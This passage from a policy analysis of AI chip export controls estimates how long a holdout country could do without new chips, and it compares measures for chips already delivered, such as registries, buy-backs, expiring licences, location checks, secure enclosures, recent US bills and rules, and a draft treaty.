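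A government that is content to rent out its existing chips can hold out for much longer. At the November 2026 price, a million H100s would earn about $21 billion a year after running costs. If rents then fell in line with the roughly 30% yearly improvement in value for money that Epoch AI reports for new chips, the owners would still make about $5.5 billion a year after three years, a quarter of the original profit. At that rate, rents would take almost seven years to fall to the running cost of 50 cents an hour, or about five years if they started from the lower price of January 2026. In either case, a government could hold out for a full term of office without its data centres closing.

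A glut would shorten that time, since new chips abroad could undercut old ones. It would also reduce the profit lost by refusing. Each missing B200 means several dollars of lost profit an hour when chips are scarce, but no lost profit once competition has pushed rental prices down to cost. Local companies could then also rent cheaply in other countries, if the coalition let them.

Refusing is also easier to reverse than the collapse in share suggests. If the holdout gave in after three years and wanted its 5% share back within a year, it would need about 7% of the world's new computing power that year, compared with 5% if it had never been cut off. Rapid growth makes old chips a small share of the total, including the ones the holdout never received. If the world's stock grew only 1.5 times a year, the holdout would lose less of its share by waiting, but recovering would be harder and would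 take 13% of the year's new computing power instead of 6%.

These figures assume that suppliers have enough chips to sell and that the holdout has the money, electricity and buildings ready for them. They also leave out customers who have moved away and engineers who have emigrated. Still, a government that thinks it can rejoin later has a reason to refuse now and see whether the coalition holds.

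The coalition may abandon a cut-off before the holdout gives in. The United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A leader who saw this may expect the next cut-off to end before it does much harm, especially if an election is due in one of the main supplier countries.

A government that wants one fixed capability loses the least by waiting. Its stock of chips shrinks slightly each year, but the number it needs for that capability falls much more, so it has no reason to give in before it has what it wants. A coalition can't outlast such a government by withholding chips, although doing so can make the government poorer.

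## What can be done about chips already delivered?

A coalition that worries about the chips a holdout already has must bargain for them, buy them or alter them, but several of the best-known proposals apply only to chips that suppliers haven't sold yet.

| Measure | Chips it covers | Does the holdout have to agree? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips in return for registering or surrendering old ones | Old and new | Yes | Under a year for a registry |
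| Buy-back or trade-in | Old | Yes, or at least the owners | Probably months |
| Renting out computing power instead of selling chips | New | No | None where data centres exist |
| Operating licences that expire | New | No, but it can refuse to buy | At least two years |
| Location checks | New, and perhaps some old ones through software | For old chips, yes | Software exists; secure hardware needs at least two years |
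| Secure enclosures | Old and new | For old chips, yes | Two to three years |

### New chips in return for old ones

Under conditional supply, the coalition sells new chips to a holdout only if the holdout either registers its old chips and screens the customers who rent them, or hands some of the old chips over. The United States has already attached such a condition to new chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened sales of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case approval. It required the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access, and capped shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers received.

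A coalition could extend this condition to every chip the buyer owns. Nvidia reportedly has such a rule. It has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Old chips count towards that half as well as new ones.

At November 2026 prices, most owners would gain by accepting customer screening as a condition of buying new chips. Suppose an owner holding out against screening has 100,000 H100s and wants to buy 40,000 B200s a year. If screening drove away a fifth of its customers and nobody replaced them, it would lose about $520 million a year. The B200s bought in a single year would earn it about $2.7 billion a year, net of their cost. An H100 made a profit of $2.45 an hour and a B200 made $7.82, so an owner could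 even give up three H100s for the right to buy one B200 and still earn more.

The offer loses its appeal in a glut, when a B200 earns no more than it costs. It also has little appeal to a government that already has enough chips for the one capability it wants. The coalition's main practical difficulty is checking that the holdout has declared all its chips.

#### Paying cash

A buy-back would need to cover the profit the owner gives up. If rents fall in line with the 30% yearly improvement in new chips, an H100 will earn about $48,000 over three years, close to its black-market price in China in 2025. Buying back all 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 billion.

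The coalition could recover most of that by renting out the same chips in a member country. Its net costs would be transport, any premium it paid, and the income lost while the chips were out of service. Two months out of service would cost about $3,600 per chip, or $360 million for the fleet.

Owners would offer their worst chips first, so the coalition should pay for working computing power rather than per chip. A standing offer to buy chips would also reward governments that refused to join and could encourage dealers to bring in more chips to sell. A trade-in limits both problems because the owner gets only the right to buy new chips, on the coalition's terms. The owner could also use the new chips to refill the emptied data centre.

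### Keeping a register

In a chip registry, data-centre operators tell a regulator which chips they own and where the chips are, and report the new owner when they sell any. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible in less than a year. Inspectors could start checking declared sites immediately by counting a random sample of chips and leaving cameras to show whether any are removed.

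Inspectors can check a small sample of the listed servers. If 1% of a site's servers are missing, inspectors who look for 300 chosen at random from the list have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99^300). The hypothetical holdout has 12,500 servers, so they would check about one in forty. However, sampling the list can't detect chips that were left off it.

Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners to prevent buyers from quietly building up a large stock and declaring only part of it. The countries that make chips would account for each one from the factory onwards. Chips sold before the directory began would remain a problem. Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips improved, but they would still limit how small a training run his system could reliably detect.

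Every year of untracked sales raises that limit, which is a reason to start early. In 2023, Shavit counted "hundreds of thousands" of chips already sold. By October 2025, Nvidia alone had shipped seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China.

A host government under pressure can also start a register. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

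### Renting instead of selling

If coalition companies keep ownership of the chips and rent out their computing power, the customer never builds up its own stock. The supplier can screen each customer and end access on the day a government breaks its promises. Renting works best when the chips are in a coalition country, because a host government could seize a foreign-owned data centre.

Cheap B200 rentals abroad could draw most customers away from the old chips, apart from those who want to avoid screening. The old chips would still be there, though.

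American policy already leans this way. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier reports to the government every month. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

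The main objection to renting comes from customers. A country that only rents computing power has none if the supplier withdraws, and its companies must send their data to machines that foreigners control. American policy on this is also unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes recent comments by the president about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad.

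### Licences that expire

A supplier could also sell chips that need a licence renewed periodically. If the owner broke the agreed rules, the regulator would not renew the licence, and the chip would stop working or slow down. With such chips, a cut-off would also affect hardware already delivered, which it does not do today.

The power that chips needing a yearly licence give the coalition depends on how long the holdout has been buying them. In the first section's example, a holdout that keeps buying for three years has 200,000 chips, of which 114,000 are new. If all the new chips needed a yearly licence, the coalition could disable 57% of the stock within a year, but the 86,000 older chips would keep running.

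Licences require chips with security features that can withstand a determined government. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such chips need at least two years of development, including testing to convince every side that nobody has planted a back door. Buyers may also refuse them, for the same reasons that China's regulator was suspicious of the H20. They can hardly refuse if every supplier includes these features, but a supplier that left them out would gain a selling point.

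### Checking where chips are

A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. Servers at known places send a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its own secret key. A signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area.

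These checks do not show who is using a chip. For a holdout's declared stock, they confirm only that the chips are still in the country, which the coalition already knew. They are more useful for stopping new chips from reaching the holdout after a cut-off, when even a small leak would do a lot to preserve its share.

Nvidia and its trade association have reportedly said different things about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests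 for comment.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for American government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Because it is software, it could in principle cover chips that customers already have. A neocloud that wants more chips has a strong reason to install it, but that reason disappears if the company no longer expects to get any.

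### Enclosures for existing servers

The most ambitious way to change old chips is to put them in secure enclosures. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof case that holds the accelerator and a small secure processor. The processor can report the accelerator's location, and more advanced versions could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The accelerator destroys itself if someone tries to interfere.

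Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing the devices would take one to two years, and making and fitting them another year. That is faster than designing a new accelerator because the secure processor can be simple and slow. But someone has to find the chips and get physical access to them, which a hostile holdout could refuse. All sides would also have to trust that nobody had hidden a back door in the device.

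Inspectors with physical access could also make a simpler change, restricting the connections between groups of chips while leaving those within each group fast. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 closely linked chips could still run models for users efficiently but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would help a coalition that wants to prevent the training of new frontier models, but it wouldn't stop unscreened customers from running old ones.

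#### Do the timings still hold?

The enclosure estimate dates from November 2024. The world had a little under 7 million H100e at the end of that year and will have about 53 million at the end of 2026, so a year may no longer be enough to fit enclosures to them all. The number of chips has grown less than the computing power, because each newer chip counts as more H100e. The large liquid-cooled racks would probably need an enclosure of their own.

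Retrofitting a single holdout's servers would be a much smaller job. If a team could retrofit two servers a day, fifty teams would finish the hypothetical holdout's 12,500 servers in 125 working days. Most of the chips would still be running by then, so the work would still be useful.

Scher and Thiergart say new secure chips would take over a year to become a large part of the world's stock, on top of the two years or more needed to develop them. The table assumes that development starts at the end of 2026 and takes exactly two years, that every chip sold afterwards is secure, and that no chips break.

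| Yearly growth of the world total | Unsecured stock when secure chips go on sale | Secure share one year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 11 times the end-2026 level | 70% | 91% |
| 2.6 times | 7 times | 62% | 85% |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 33% | 56% |

At the late-2026 growth rate, the estimate looks right about shares of computing power. But unsecured computing power would also grow by about 300 million H100e during the two years of development, on top of the 53 million already there. Rapid growth makes the old chips a small fraction of the total sooner, but also leaves many more of them. If a holdout is cut off from supply, its secure share stays at zero however fast computing power grows elsewhere.

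### American law in early December 2026

#### Location bills

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry some safeguard against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March. That version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

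Eastland says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and that it underwent minimal changes. On 3 December, Eastland reports, the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but as of 4 December it had not voted on the final text.

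The March text gives the department up to a year to act. It covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, according to passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Under that wording, an H100 that has been in the same data centre since 2023 falls outside the law until it changes hands or crosses a border. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections, arguing that only random or very short-notice ones are reliable.

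#### The remote-access rule

The interim rule on remote access goes further by treating a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if the chip never moves. According to WilmerHale, the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it.

The licence requirement also creates a limited form of customer screening. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from China or the other listed countries, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to need information about their customers' customers too. But the requirement covers only large amounts of computing power, and only for companies linked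 to those countries, so it does not apply to dangerous customers from elsewhere.

None of this needs the host government's consent, though the rule may have a weak legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing power was not an export. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit authority over such services. The House passed that act by 369 votes to 22 in January (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bureau now holds that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with open disbelief. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package, also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

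In a holdout country, the rule's main penalty is the loss of future chips, so it works much like conditional supply. But the Commerce Department also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. A threat to a country's other exports doesn't weaken as its data centres age or as its government adapts to going without new chips.

### A treaty that covers old chips

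*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal. The draft treaty, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22.

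Under the agreement, no one could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. The parties would have 120 days to move larger clusters into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no private individuals would be affected. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations.

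The draft counts a broken chip as working until there is certified proof of its destruction, because workshops like those in Shenzhen can return a written-off chip to service.

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, so old chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them. They reject a purely voluntary register because some owners would refuse to take part and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. The coalition they propose would use sales records, intelligence work, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice to find chips.

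Some of that search could go ahead in a country that hadn't signed, but finding a chip doesn't bring it under control. For non-members, the draft relies first on export controls and sanctions, and allows countries to escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. It also bans much research into better algorithms, because otherwise its limit of 16 H100e would have to fall threefold every year to offer the same protection.

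The treaty would require its members to give up a great deal, including the American lead in AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and building up. A coalition that only wants to screen customers could still adopt the rule on broken chips, which would add little burden to a registry.

### Do threats make countries build their own chips?

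Any measure that relies on withholding chips may push buyers to find other sources. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column, warns that friendly countries won't build around American technology if Washington can abruptly cut them off, and that "they will build alternatives." The column offers little evidence, but India's supercomputers of the early 1990s are a precedent, and Huawei appears to have stockpiled a large number of foreign parts.

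Most countries cannot make competitive AI chips, and even Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The United States is also trying to slow China's progress. The MATCH Act, the third bill in the defence package, would restrict sales of chip-making machines to China, including deep-ultraviolet lithography systems, and press allies to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

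Chip-making machines raise the same problem as the chips, because Chinese factories already have many of them. An earlier version of the act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that are already installed. The version heading for a vote would only require them to get permission first, Eastland reports.

But a holdout doesn't have to make chips if it can buy them from China. A tenth of Huawei's output in 2025 was about 53,000 H100e, more than the 40,000 H100s that the hypothetical holdout usually buys each year. Exports on that scale would be a tiny share of the world's AI chips, but they could replace everything the coalition withheld from one small country. China's own shortage of computing power makes such exports unlikely for now. They would become more likely if Huawei's output grew, or if Beijing decided that supplying an ally mattered more than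 using the chips at home.

Stockpiling is the more immediate danger, because it adds to the chips that unscreened customers can rent. If the coalition announces expiring licences two years before they are ready, the hypothetical holdout can increase its stock of unlicensed chips from 100,000 to 168,000 just by buying at its normal rate. The coalition can write other conditions, such as registration and customer screening, into sales contracts straight away, which leaves buyers no time to stockpile before they apply.

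Predictable conditions should also drive fewer governments to substitutes than sudden bans would, because a government that knows what it must do to keep receiving chips has less reason to pay for worse ones. The Blaze column itself calls for a form of conditional supply, with privileged access for partners that meet strong security standards.
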